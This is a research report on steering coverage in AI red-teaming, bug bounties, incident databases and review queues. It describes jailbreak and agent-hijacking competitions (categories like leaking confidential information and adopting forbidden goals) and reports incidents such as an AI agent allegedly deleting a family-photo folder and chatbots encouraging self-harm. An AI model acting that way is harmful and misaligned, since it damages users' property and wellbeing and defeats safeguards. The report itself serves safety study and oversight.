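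This strengthens the prediction that rewards can move people towards neglected work, which the birdwatching game supported only weakly. It does not show that rewards move people into unfamiliar subjects. Someone who can already break into Google's systems can switch to a more valuable one without learning a new field, but a specialist in hijacking AI agents may not know what dose is safe.

### Competition between bounty programmes

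Bounty hunters also choose which programme to work on. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a website that connects companies with hunters. Discoveries in a programme fell after its launch, and newly launched programmes drew reports away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues explain that each new flaw in an old programme is harder to find than the last, and that rewards seldom rise fast enough to compensate. New programmes still have flaws that are easy to find. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) also notes that older programmes struggle to keep their hunters.

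Hunters often duplicate one another's work. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40% of submissions. Someone may spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because another person reported it first. In an economic model from *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), hunters put more effort into a type of flaw when the payoff is larger and less when more rivals are looking for it. If five equally skilled people are looking for the same $10,000 flaw, each can expect $2,000, so a $3,000 flaw that nobody else is looking for is the better choice.

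Popularity attracted listeners in the music market, but it should deter hunters when a bounty pays only the first finder, so their effort should spread out. Hunters can avoid crowded categories only if they know which ones are crowded, and a table of prices does not show this. A developer could add the number of recent reports in each category, so that hunters could see which are crowded and which are neglected. This might backfire if hunters took a large number as a sign that a category is full of easy flaws. None of these studies tested such a display.

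The evidence conflicts on whether a developer that raises rewards in one programme will draw researchers away from its others. Maillart and colleagues found competition between programmes on HackerOne, which may have needed similar skills. Wang and colleagues found that very few researchers worked in both the Google programme with higher rewards and the two with unchanged ones, but Google's programmes covered different kinds of problem. They could not see whether the productive newcomers had left bounty programmes at other companies.

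This research suggests that AI developers should launch a separate bounty programme for a neglected category. One for harmful medical advice, for example, would look new and uncrowded, and it might attract people who would never notice an extra line in an older programme's list of rewards. Interest would probably fade, though, as it did on HackerOne.

### Timed challenges

A timed challenge lets the organiser decide when each target becomes available. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held one sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. The challenge had 44 scenarios in four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting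 forbidden goals, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions. Gray Swan released the scenarios in four weekly waves.

Releasing the scenarios in waves should have helped to spread effort over time, because nobody could spend the whole month on the first week's scenarios. It also gave each set the novelty that attracts bounty hunters. The prizes, worth $171,800 in all, probably encouraged participants to choose different kinds of target. Some rewarded the total number of successes, which encourages people to choose easy targets. Attempts to elicit confidential information succeeded in 17.1% of sessions, compared with 7.0% for attempts to get forbidden goals adopted, so a participant who only wanted a high total would have averaged about 2.4 times as many successes per session by trying for leaks. Other prizes went to the first person to succeed at something, which encourages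 people to try targets that nobody has beaten.

Zou and colleagues report success rates for the four categories but not the number of attempts in each, so readers cannot tell which prizes had more influence. Future organisers could easily publish those numbers. They could also vary the prizes between waves, for example by paying for total successes in two of the weeks and for first successes in the other two.

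A public exercise can recruit widely but test AI in only a few situations. In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot that any adult living in the United States could join. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 457 people enrolled and looked for failures in three situations: a meal planner that might give dangerous advice, a travel adviser that might get facts wrong, and a film and television guide that might reveal spoilers. A varied group could find more kinds of failure within these situations but could not test others, so a participant with expertise in, say, debt advice had no opportunity to use it.

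That October, the organisers of a follow-up exercise at a security conference selected red-teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers and asked them to look for six categories of risk in office software. Choosing by score rewards general red-teaming skill, but someone who excels at getting spoilers out of a film guide may be little help in finding privacy risks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* does not report how the testers divided their time in either exercise.

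### Recruiting people by field or language

An organiser who recruits by field decides which subjects need testers, then looks for people who know those subjects. This avoids the main weakness of gap cues, which is that the emptiest categories may have no suitable volunteers. In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to apply to its Red Teaming Network and listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, finance and linguistics. It also looked for people from different parts of the world who spoke more than one language.

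A network with varied members may still do a narrow range of testing. OpenAI said it would choose members for each project and some might work as little as five hours a year. If most projects concerned biology and cybersecurity, an anthropologist could stay in the network for years without testing anything. An outsider could judge coverage only by knowing how many hours members worked in each field, which the call for applications could not show.

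OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a newer arrangement called expert probing. OpenAI asked specialists in biology to try realistic tasks of their own on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and to score how much the models would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which it uses to test particular safeguards. The developer chooses the field and the experts decide what to try within it, so they can raise problems the developer had not thought of.

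For GPT-5, OpenAI also commissioned outside organisations to test areas such as planning laboratory work, offensive hacking, deception and working alone for long periods. A failure in any of these could be very serious, and OpenAI seems to have focused on them deliberately. It pays outside assessors regardless of what they find, so they aren't tempted to look only for easy flaws. But they also aren't rewarded for persisting with hard ones, so the quality of the work depends more on whom OpenAI hires.

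Language and culture can serve as fields too. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a challenge on cultural bias in AI models that covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. A list of suggested topics given to English speakers could not have achieved this coverage. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* notes that most collections of test prompts are in English, so exercises of this kind fill a gap that might otherwise persist in later testing.

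Matching testers to subjects may help more with recognising harmful output than with eliciting it. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), people tried to make a chatbot produce hateful or stereotyped statements about particular groups. Testers who belonged to the group were not significantly more successful than other testers. When judging the conversations, members of the group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other people. A developer that cannot find enough Portuguese-speaking nurses to test its chatbot might therefore do best to have the ones it finds judge other people's results.

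### Assigning combinations of categories

STAR's main purpose was to control coverage. Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wrote software that generated separate instructions for every conversation. The instructions specified which rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group. Testers chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 people completed 8,360 conversations, and the researchers paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush.

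Even direct assignment depends on who is available. The assignments covered races, genders and combinations of the two evenly, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough matching participants from these groups.

To compare STAR with other exercises, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's exercise, a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON, and a set that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They grouped them by content into 20 clusters. The table gives effective numbers calculated from their counts.

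| | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | Mostly the tester | Mostly the tester | Mostly the organiser | The user |
| Effective number of clusters (out of 20) | 8.3 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Largest cluster | Help with malicious acts (21%) | Refusals and AI training (18%) | Gender and race bias (25%) | Advice and recommendations (30%) |
| Share on advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30% |

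By this measure STAR was slightly more concentrated than the two freer exercises. It could still be spread evenly across demographic groups, because most of those groups fall into the same few clusters about bias and hate. Weidinger and colleagues meant to concentrate on these subjects. They conclude that open instructions do not give broader coverage than detailed ones, which is a little stronger than the evidence justifies. The three exercises covered a broadly similar range, and the differences could come from the chatbots, the testers or the clustering method. STAR clearly had more control, since its largest clusters matched the instructions, while people at DEF CON and in Anthropic's exercise gathered around subjects that the organisers had not singled out.

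The last row of the table is the most worrying, because advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged but almost none of those in any red-teaming exercise. Flagged conversations are a poor target on their own, since users may flag an answer that is merely annoying, and a criminal has no reason to flag a helpful one. But red-teamers in all three exercises rarely tested the most common kind of complaint, despite very different instructions across the exercises. Assigning categories can ensure that people test everything on the list, but somebody still has to notice when a category is missing, for example by comparing the list with users' complaints.

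Random combinations also show where categories interact. The chatbot in STAR was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests of race and gender would not have fully revealed this pattern. The analysis was exploratory, but an open exercise might not have produced enough conversations about each combination to attempt it.

The number of combinations grows quickly. An organiser who combined 20 harms, ten languages and five uses would have 1,000 combinations to cover, and 8,360 conversations would provide only about eight for each. Weidinger and colleagues also found that people can keep only so much in mind, and limited each instruction to five features. They warn that overly rigid instructions may prevent specialists from using their knowledge, and suggest offering them the combinations as starting points, which would turn the assignment back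 into a cue.

Some evidence also favors keeping assigned categories fairly broad. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, AI agents did better on autonomy (19.2% against 15.3%) and physical harm (14.6% against 12.5%) when the instructions named a general kind of harm instead of a very specific one. For psychological harm, the specific instructions worked better. Human testers may respond differently.

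Some subjects are distressing to test. Anthropic let its crowdworkers avoid them, and STAR let people opt out of tasks. An organiser should offer that choice, but refusals will leave gaps in the most disturbing categories unless somebody records the refusals and finds other testers willing to do the work.

### Concentrating on severe risks

A red-teaming programme may direct all its participants to one goal rather than seek wide coverage. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) describes a private programme in which every participant tries to find a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's safeguards on a fixed set of biological challenges. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants describe their experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement.

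The best reason for such a programme is that one missed flaw could do enormous harm. Suppose a serious biological flaw exists and each tester has an independent 5% chance of finding it. Ten testers would then have a 40% chance of finding it, 30 would have a 79% chance, and 40 would have an 87% chance. Moving ten of 40 testers off biology would lower the chance of finding the flaw by about 9 percentage points. If those ten moved to an untested category that contained an equally hard-to-find flaw, they would have a 40% chance of finding that one. Keeping them on biology is better only if the biological flaw would do more than about 4.7 times as much harm as the other flaw.

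A flaw that could help someone start an epidemic is easily 4.7 times as serious as a chatbot that gives bad financial advice to thousands of people. That factor is harder to reach when the neglected category is also severe. The calculation also assumes that testers work independently. If they all try similar methods, the last ten add less than 9 points, and the case for moving them is stronger. A developer could reduce this overlap by recruiting people with different backgrounds for the same challenge.

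Secrecy is another reason for a separate programme. A successful attack on biological safeguards could be dangerous in itself, so it makes sense to limit who takes part and what they can publish. Judging by its structure, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks partly for this reason. It refers interested researchers to private campaigns on particular harms. Separate programmes also need not compete for the same people, since a biologist who applies for the private programme might never have looked at the public one.

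Judging by Google's experience, doubling the reward should attract more effort from specialists. But OpenAI's announcement does not include how many people took part or how many attempts they made before the increase. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the higher reward brought in new testers, made existing ones work harder or only raised costs.

The strongest objection to deliberately concentrating testers is that it works only for risks someone has already identified. Whether or not participants in the Bio Bounty succeed at OpenAI's challenge, they might learn nothing about a severe risk outside it. A developer can guard against this by letting some testers choose their own targets, and the first few such testers are probably the most valuable. In the example above, a single tester in an untested category has a 5% chance of finding its flaw, while the fortieth tester on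 biology adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of finding the flaw there.

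## Collecting incident reports

Unlike red-teaming, which looks for failures deliberately, incident reporting starts with a failure that has already affected somebody, often when nobody was checking. Public collections of these reports depend not only on what goes wrong but also on what journalists cover and where a few contributors look. Editors can partly correct for this by searching for reports from neglected regions, but they find only failures that someone has already written about. Developers often know more, and the law requires some of them to tell regulators, though rarely the public.

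### From a failure to a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone must be able to notice the harm (detection) and recognise that an AI system failed (attribution). A record of it must exist and survive (recording), then reach somebody who reports it (disclosure and reporting). A database must pick up that report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

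Some failures pass all six easily. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that in 2025 mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student. Both the harm and the system that caused it were obvious at once. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant has the money to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts fall between these extremes.

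The table follows 1,000 failures of each of two kinds. In one, a company's chatbot gives an American customer a shocking answer. In the other, an automated system wrongly stops somebody's benefits in a country with little English-language news. The pass rates are illustrative, and each applies only to the failures that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Chatbot: pass rate | Chatbot: failures left | Benefits: pass rate | Benefits: failures left |
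|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | 95% | 855 | 60% | 360 |
| Recording | 90% | 770 | 70% | 252 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 80% | 616 | 50% | 126 |
| Capture | 80% | 492 | 50% | 63 |
| Scope | 95% | 468 | 80% | 50 |

The chatbot's rate is at most 1.6 times the benefits system's at each stage, but the database ends up with over nine times as many chatbot incidents as benefits incidents. Someone who looked only at the database would think chatbots caused 90% of these failures, when they caused half.

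A gap cue aimed at people who read the news can improve only capture. Even if editors captured every published report about benefits, the final count would only double, from 50 to 101, because only 126 of the 1,000 failures reach a publication and a fifth of those are out of scope. Telling claimants whenever software had made the decision could improve an earlier stage, attribution. If it raised attribution from 60% to 95%, the count would rise to 80 without any extra searching, or to 160 if editors also captured every published report.

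### What contributors to the AI Incident Database see

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people who send in published reports. They can paste a link into a box on the home page, which adds it to a review queue, or fill in a longer form. Editors then attach the report to an existing incident or create a new one. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 934 of them anonymous and the rest from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read. Others set up keyword alerts, search for cases or use translation software to cover foreign news.

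Contributors to the AI Incident Database see many salience cues. In July 2025 its home page opened with the latest reports, two of them about ChatGPT, and ranked contributors on a leaderboard. A menu linked to the submission queue and a digest of AI news. The database's *Apps and Summaries* lists further displays, including a calendar of each person's submissions and charts of how long incidents take to reach the press and which publications report them.

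The latest reports draw attention to stories that journalists have already noticed, and a news digest probably does the same. The leaderboard rewards the number of reports, whatever their subject. None of the listed displays is a gap cue, because none directly shows which countries or kinds of harm have too few reports. A careful reader might still notice missing regions in the chart of publications.

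The leaderboard also shows how few people determine coverage. In July 2025 it credited Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, with 533 new incidents, nearly half of the roughly 1,150 that the database had numbered by then. The next named contributor had 93. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found the same pattern in individual reports. A few people had submitted hundreds, most had submitted one, and the most prolific were current or former editors. Changing what one editor searches for could therefore affect coverage more than showing a cue to dozens of occasional contributors.

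The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit an event when they are unsure whether it qualifies, and editors then apply stricter tests. Atherton and McGregor (2026) updated these tests in October 2026 in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An incident needs a specific event, adequate evidence, and harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without an AI system. The guide normally excludes forecasts, routine outages, errors that nobody acts on, and statistics that cannot be traced to particular events. For example, a private draft of a legal brief with an invented citation counts only once a lawyer files it in court.

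Contributors fill in a form with the source's web address, title, author, dates and text, and say whether it documents an incident or only a hazard (labelled an "issue" in the database). The form has no list of harms to steer their answers, but it requires a published source. The mother whose son's school accused him of cheating because of an AI detector has no web address to enter unless a newspaper covers the case or she writes about it online. Atherton and McGregor allow firsthand social media posts when these are the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate them.

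### Searching for missed regions

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to counter the bias towards English-language and easily searchable incidents by checking local news, regulators' websites and technical notices, and by searching in other languages. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes one such effort between February and April 2026, when Atherton searched news sources and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans for cases that the database had missed. The database added 109 incidents in that period, and the new records include an apparently AI-generated video that used an Albanian doctor's likeness to sell a "miracle" cream, and four Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024.

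These records filled a gap in geography and language, but most of them also added to the largest category. Atherton counted 22 cases of consumer fraud using synthetic media, and at least nine came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those nine, fraud would have had 13 records, roughly as many as political misinformation. The choice of sources may explain this. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on viral fakes, so their websites are more likely to cover a fake doctor than a faulty benefits system. To find more cases of faulty benefits systems, an editor could search court decisions and auditors' reports in the same countries.

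Atherton's categories also hide some concentration. The 109 incidents look well spread across 11 groups, with an effective number of 8.7, but three of the groups (consumer fraud, political misinformation and sexual abuse) consist largely of fake images, audio and video. Merging them gives one group of 49 incidents and lowers the effective number to 4.1. The merged groups might be more useful for studying the technology, though the original ones might better show which kinds of victim the database covers.

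### Different databases, different counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automates nearly all of this work. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news about AI from around the world and language models to sort the events into incidents, hazards and other stories. The OECD listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards in late October 2026 and 19,565 in early December, an increase of roughly 24 a day. Atherton's 109 incidents over three months average just over one a day.

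Much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts. Six of the nine most recent entries on 2 December were hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One was a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. The monitor can also split one event into several. In October it had two entries for AI systems' discovery of serious flaws in the programming language PHP, one labelled a hazard and the other an incident. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a later follow-up as a new event.

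Their search for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm shows how misleading the totals can be. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor and 12 in the AIID. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained from the OECD monitor and six from the AIID. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the OECD monitor's disadvantage, because nobody can download its data in bulk and the researchers had to search a filtered selection.

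The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works more like the AIID. Members of the public submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors review them. All three collections rely heavily on journalism, but their samples can be very different. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues studied, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged duplicates across the three, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD, so an analysis of the pooled databases mostly describes the OECD's news feed.

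### Which companies, countries and harms appear

Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They also expect it to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm from ordinary administration, but they give no figures for either.

Counts by company illustrate the problem. At least four of the nine chatbot incidents in Atherton's roundup involved ChatGPT, but Mengesha and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI received around 60% of web traffic to the main generative AI services by the end of 2025. ChatGPT's share of incidents is not obviously high relative to its use, and nine incidents are too few to tell. Atherton and McGregor add that a company's total may rise because it sells many products or because editors have changed how they tag old records.

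The OECD's automated monitor offers a small comparison of country coverage. Its 18 most recent entries in early December 2026 concerned at least ten countries. Six were about the United States, two each about Greece and South Korea, and one each about others, including Denmark and Egypt. This range is wider than a search of the American press would produce, though a single day's news can easily change the mix. The monitor still depends on media coverage, so it will miss countries where journalists cannot investigate or publish freely.

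Jiao and colleagues found that the incidents involving children mostly harmed how AI depicted them, their dignity and their mental health. These harms appeared alongside misuse, weak governance and unsuitable deployment more often than alongside defects in a model. The findings are useful for deciding which safeguards might have prevented the reported cases. They are less useful for judging which harms are most common, because a fake nude picture gives police and reporters something to investigate, whereas a tutoring program that slowly weakens a child's reading may leave no single event to report.

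Gradual harm is also hard to record in a list of events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to contribute or when the harm ended. Editors also had to choose between one record for the scandal and one for each family. With a single record, a scandal that affected thousands of families counts the same as one fake advertisement.

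### Whether publicity brings in more reports

Publicity can change what people report as well as what journalists cover. Drug regulators have studied this for longer than anyone in AI, because they depend on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. After a public warning, more people may recognise a side effect or think it worth reporting, even if it hasn't become more common. Researchers call the increase *stimulated reporting* and the distortion it causes *notoriety bias*.

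In an extreme case, New Zealand received more than 1,400 reports of side effects from a widely used thyroid tablet in the 18 months after the maker changed its inactive ingredients in 2007. The country had recorded 14 in the 30 years before that, the psychologist Kate Faasse and colleagues wrote in the *BMJ* in 2009. Tests showed that the active ingredient was the same, and the media had covered the story intensively. Some patients may have reacted to the new ingredients, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise. In a later study, Faasse and colleagues found that reports of particular symptoms increased after television news mentioned them.

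In 2014 Keith Hoffman and colleagues found that most official safety alerts did not noticeably increase the number of reports to the US reporting system. A warning could still have changed which side effects people reported without changing a drug's total, so this result does not rule out the pattern that Faasse and colleagues saw.

Notoriety bias could be stronger for AI than for drugs. Drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, so reports arrive steadily regardless of the news, and regulators can compare them with prescriptions. For AI, the same newspaper article is often both the warning and the report. A story about a chatbot and a suicide alerts the public, becomes an entry in a database and may lead lawyers and reporters to look for similar cases.

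The self-harm figures are consistent with such an effect but cannot establish it. Individual cases in the AIID tripled from two in 2024 to six in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations increased by a factor of only 1.7. With counts this small, a difference of a few cases would close the gap. The conversations also became less dangerous on average, though a reader who saw only the rising number of incidents would probably have assumed the opposite. The share in which the chatbot responded badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

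### What developers know and what they pass on

Developers can learn about failures without waiting for press reports. Many chatbots have a button for flagging bad answers, and companies also hear about problems from customer support, bounty hunters and their own monitoring. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the roughly 850 million weekly users that Mengesha and colleagues cite for December, that would be nearly 1.3 million people. No public database could have produced this figure, although it measures people at risk rather than harmful answers.

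Little of this knowledge reaches the public record as incident reports. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. The AIID has invited developers and deployers to respond publicly to incidents, but according to Richards and colleagues, only 5.8% of new incidents had a response by March 2025. Formal responses were few even when a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, which made it clear whom to hold responsible.

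Companies may have more reason to publicise harm to themselves than harm to others. Atherton's roundup includes Anthropic's announcement that three Chinese AI companies had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It also includes an allegation that OpenAI did not alert Canadian police after its systems flagged violent chats before a school shooting. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but in both, the developer had information that outsiders lacked and could largely decide whether to share it.

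Developers also hold the details that explain why a failure happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack an agent's reasoning, browsing history and other potentially sensitive information. In another case from the roundup, Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs while organising a desktop. The owner can describe the loss, but might need activity logs to find out whether the agent misunderstood the request or one of its tools malfunctioned.

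Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and give investigators access on request. An incident programme could therefore ask the public for a short account and get the logs later. If it required technical details at the start, it would receive better evidence from companies and security researchers but might lose reports from members of the public such as the owner of the photographs.

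### Legal duties to report

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act require providers to report a "serious incident". Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who qualifies for public benefits, report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 usually gives providers 15 days to report after they become aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and disrupted infrastructure.

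Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for Article 73, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the underlying rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027 or later. A company therefore needs to check which date applies to its product.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.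 The public can also report incidents to the office. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

European reporting could catch some of the failures that journalists miss. If a benefits system wrongly stopped payments, its provider might have to report it even if no newspaper had noticed. That would help get the system's failures disclosed, but not added to a public database, because the authorities have no duty to publish or combine the reports. The provider would also have to detect the failure and decide that it was serious enough to report. A companion chatbot that deepened a user's depression might fall outside Article 73, since most chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. SB 53 would not cover either case unless the harm were part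 of a catastrophe.

### Whether lists and triggers broaden coverage

The best evidence on mandatory triggers comes from American company filings. Firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with filings by the companies involved and found that in half of them, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes.

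A disclosure rule based on financial importance directs attention to harms that cost the company money, as two incidents in November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show. When Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the company had already warned investors about that type of risk. It had given no matching warning about changes to its search engine that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. The rule seems to have worked as written, because the outlets' losses mattered less to Alphabet's investors than a chatbot that might drive away customers or lead to lawsuits.

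A duty to disclose can produce more disclosure without making it more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. Mandatory disclosure can still reduce the harm it targets. In another study they cite, injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings.

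The categories on a voluntary form may influence people less, since they can ignore them, but no experiment appears to have tested this for AI incidents. Research on existing reports does show that fixed lists can miss some kinds of harm. Jiao and colleagues found that lists designed for adults could not adequately describe some incidents involving children, so they added categories such as compulsive use and over-reliance. The OECD monitor placed a lawsuit alleging that Google's AI tools erode schoolchildren's critical thinking under "other".

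*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the US government require companies to disclose severe AI incidents and also set up a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's aviation database. It also recommends that insurers pool their own records and consider requiring a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Insurers would learn of losses that never reached the news, but mainly policyholders' losses. The voluntary database would capture the widest range of incidents, because it could accept reports of harms that no law or insurance policy had named.

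A form for such a database could start with a blank space for what happened and ask for a category afterwards, so that people would not have to find their experience on a list before reporting it. Examples would help those unsure what counts as an incident, but they could also influence what people report, as the symptoms mentioned on New Zealand television did. If wrong medication doses were the only example, the database would probably receive more reports of them whether or not they had become more common. Showing different examples to different visitors, as with red-teamers, would spread that influence across more types of incident.

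## Reviewing and ranking what comes in

An organiser who persuades people to report neglected kinds of failure still needs somebody to examine the reports. Reviewers are often scarcer than contributors, and they tend to start at the top of their list. The order of that list is therefore a second salience cue, and it can cancel the effect of the original prompt to report. For example, if a hundred people report wrong medical advice but reviewers never reach those reports, coverage of that problem does not improve.

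### How exposure decides which notes succeed

Most notes on Community Notes never leave their initial status, and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, argues that AI has made writing notes so fast that selecting them is now the main bottleneck. Part of the obstacle is the penalty in X's scoring model, which works as though every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. To overcome it, a note with *k* ratings needs an average surplus of at least:

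0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / *k*)

The surplus is how much more favourably people rated the note than the model predicts from their generosity and viewpoint. A note needs an average surplus of 0.76 with 10 ratings, but only 0.47 with 50. A note that more raters see can therefore succeed with weaker approval.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met X's other main conditions for publication but whose helpfulness scores were too low. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings, although later raters might have been less favourable. But among those notes that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings after the first day from contributors who had earned the right to write notes, and 68.8% received none after the third.

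The trial by Li and Bakker shows how much a note's timing matters. On posts with both human and AI notes, people wrote 66% of their notes before the AI wrote its own. Across the trial, human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and X published 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. Yet raters who judged every note on a post scored the AI notes slightly higher. The gap in the number of ratings seemed to disappear when human and AI notes appeared at about the same time.

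Meta's rating feed prioritizes notes on recent and viral posts, and may feature notes more prominently when contributors already agree they are helpful. This makes sense for a platform that wants to correct a post while people are still sharing it. But viral posts already attract more requests and more writers, so the feed gives their subjects a further advantage. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes.

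The order of the queue can also affect what people write later. Indicator reported on research comparing contributors whose first note scored just above or just below the publication threshold. Publication made people 5% more likely to write again. The effect is small, but if raters seldom reach notes on health, the people who write them have slightly less reason to return.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 publications but missed about a quarter of the notes that X had published. The rule requires the equivalent of about eight typical ratings, so it would not help notes that hardly anyone sees.

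### A queue of twelve reports

Suppose a chatbot's developer receives 12 reports on Monday morning, three in each of four categories, so the effective number of categories is 4. Reviewers can examine two reports a day and the next batch arrives on Thursday, so they will get through six. Other volunteers have voted for the reports they find most interesting:

- **Cyberattacks:** 90, 75 and 40 votes
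- **Weapons:** 60, 50 and 25 votes
- **Self-harm:** 30, 15 and 8 votes
- **Medical advice:** 10, 5 and 2 votes

The table compares three ways of ordering the reviews. The last two orderings reserve one place for the most-voted report in each category and fill the other two places by votes. "Cyber 1" is the most-voted cyberattack report, and so on.

| Review time | Most votes first | Reserved places first | Reserved places as late as possible |
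|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Cyber 1 | Cyber 1 | Cyber 1 |
| Monday afternoon | Cyber 2 | Weapons 1 | Cyber 2 |
| Tuesday morning | Weapons 1 | Self-harm 1 | Weapons 1 |
| Tuesday afternoon | Weapons 2 | Medical 1 | Weapons 2 |
| Wednesday morning | Cyber 3 | Cyber 2 | Self-harm 1 |
| Wednesday afternoon | Self-harm 1 | Weapons 2 | Medical 1 |
| Effective number of categories reviewed | 2.57 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

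Ranking by votes cuts the effective number from 4 to 2.57, and nobody reads a report about medical advice. If every later batch looks the same, nobody will ever read the medical advice reports, because new reports with more votes will keep ranking above them.

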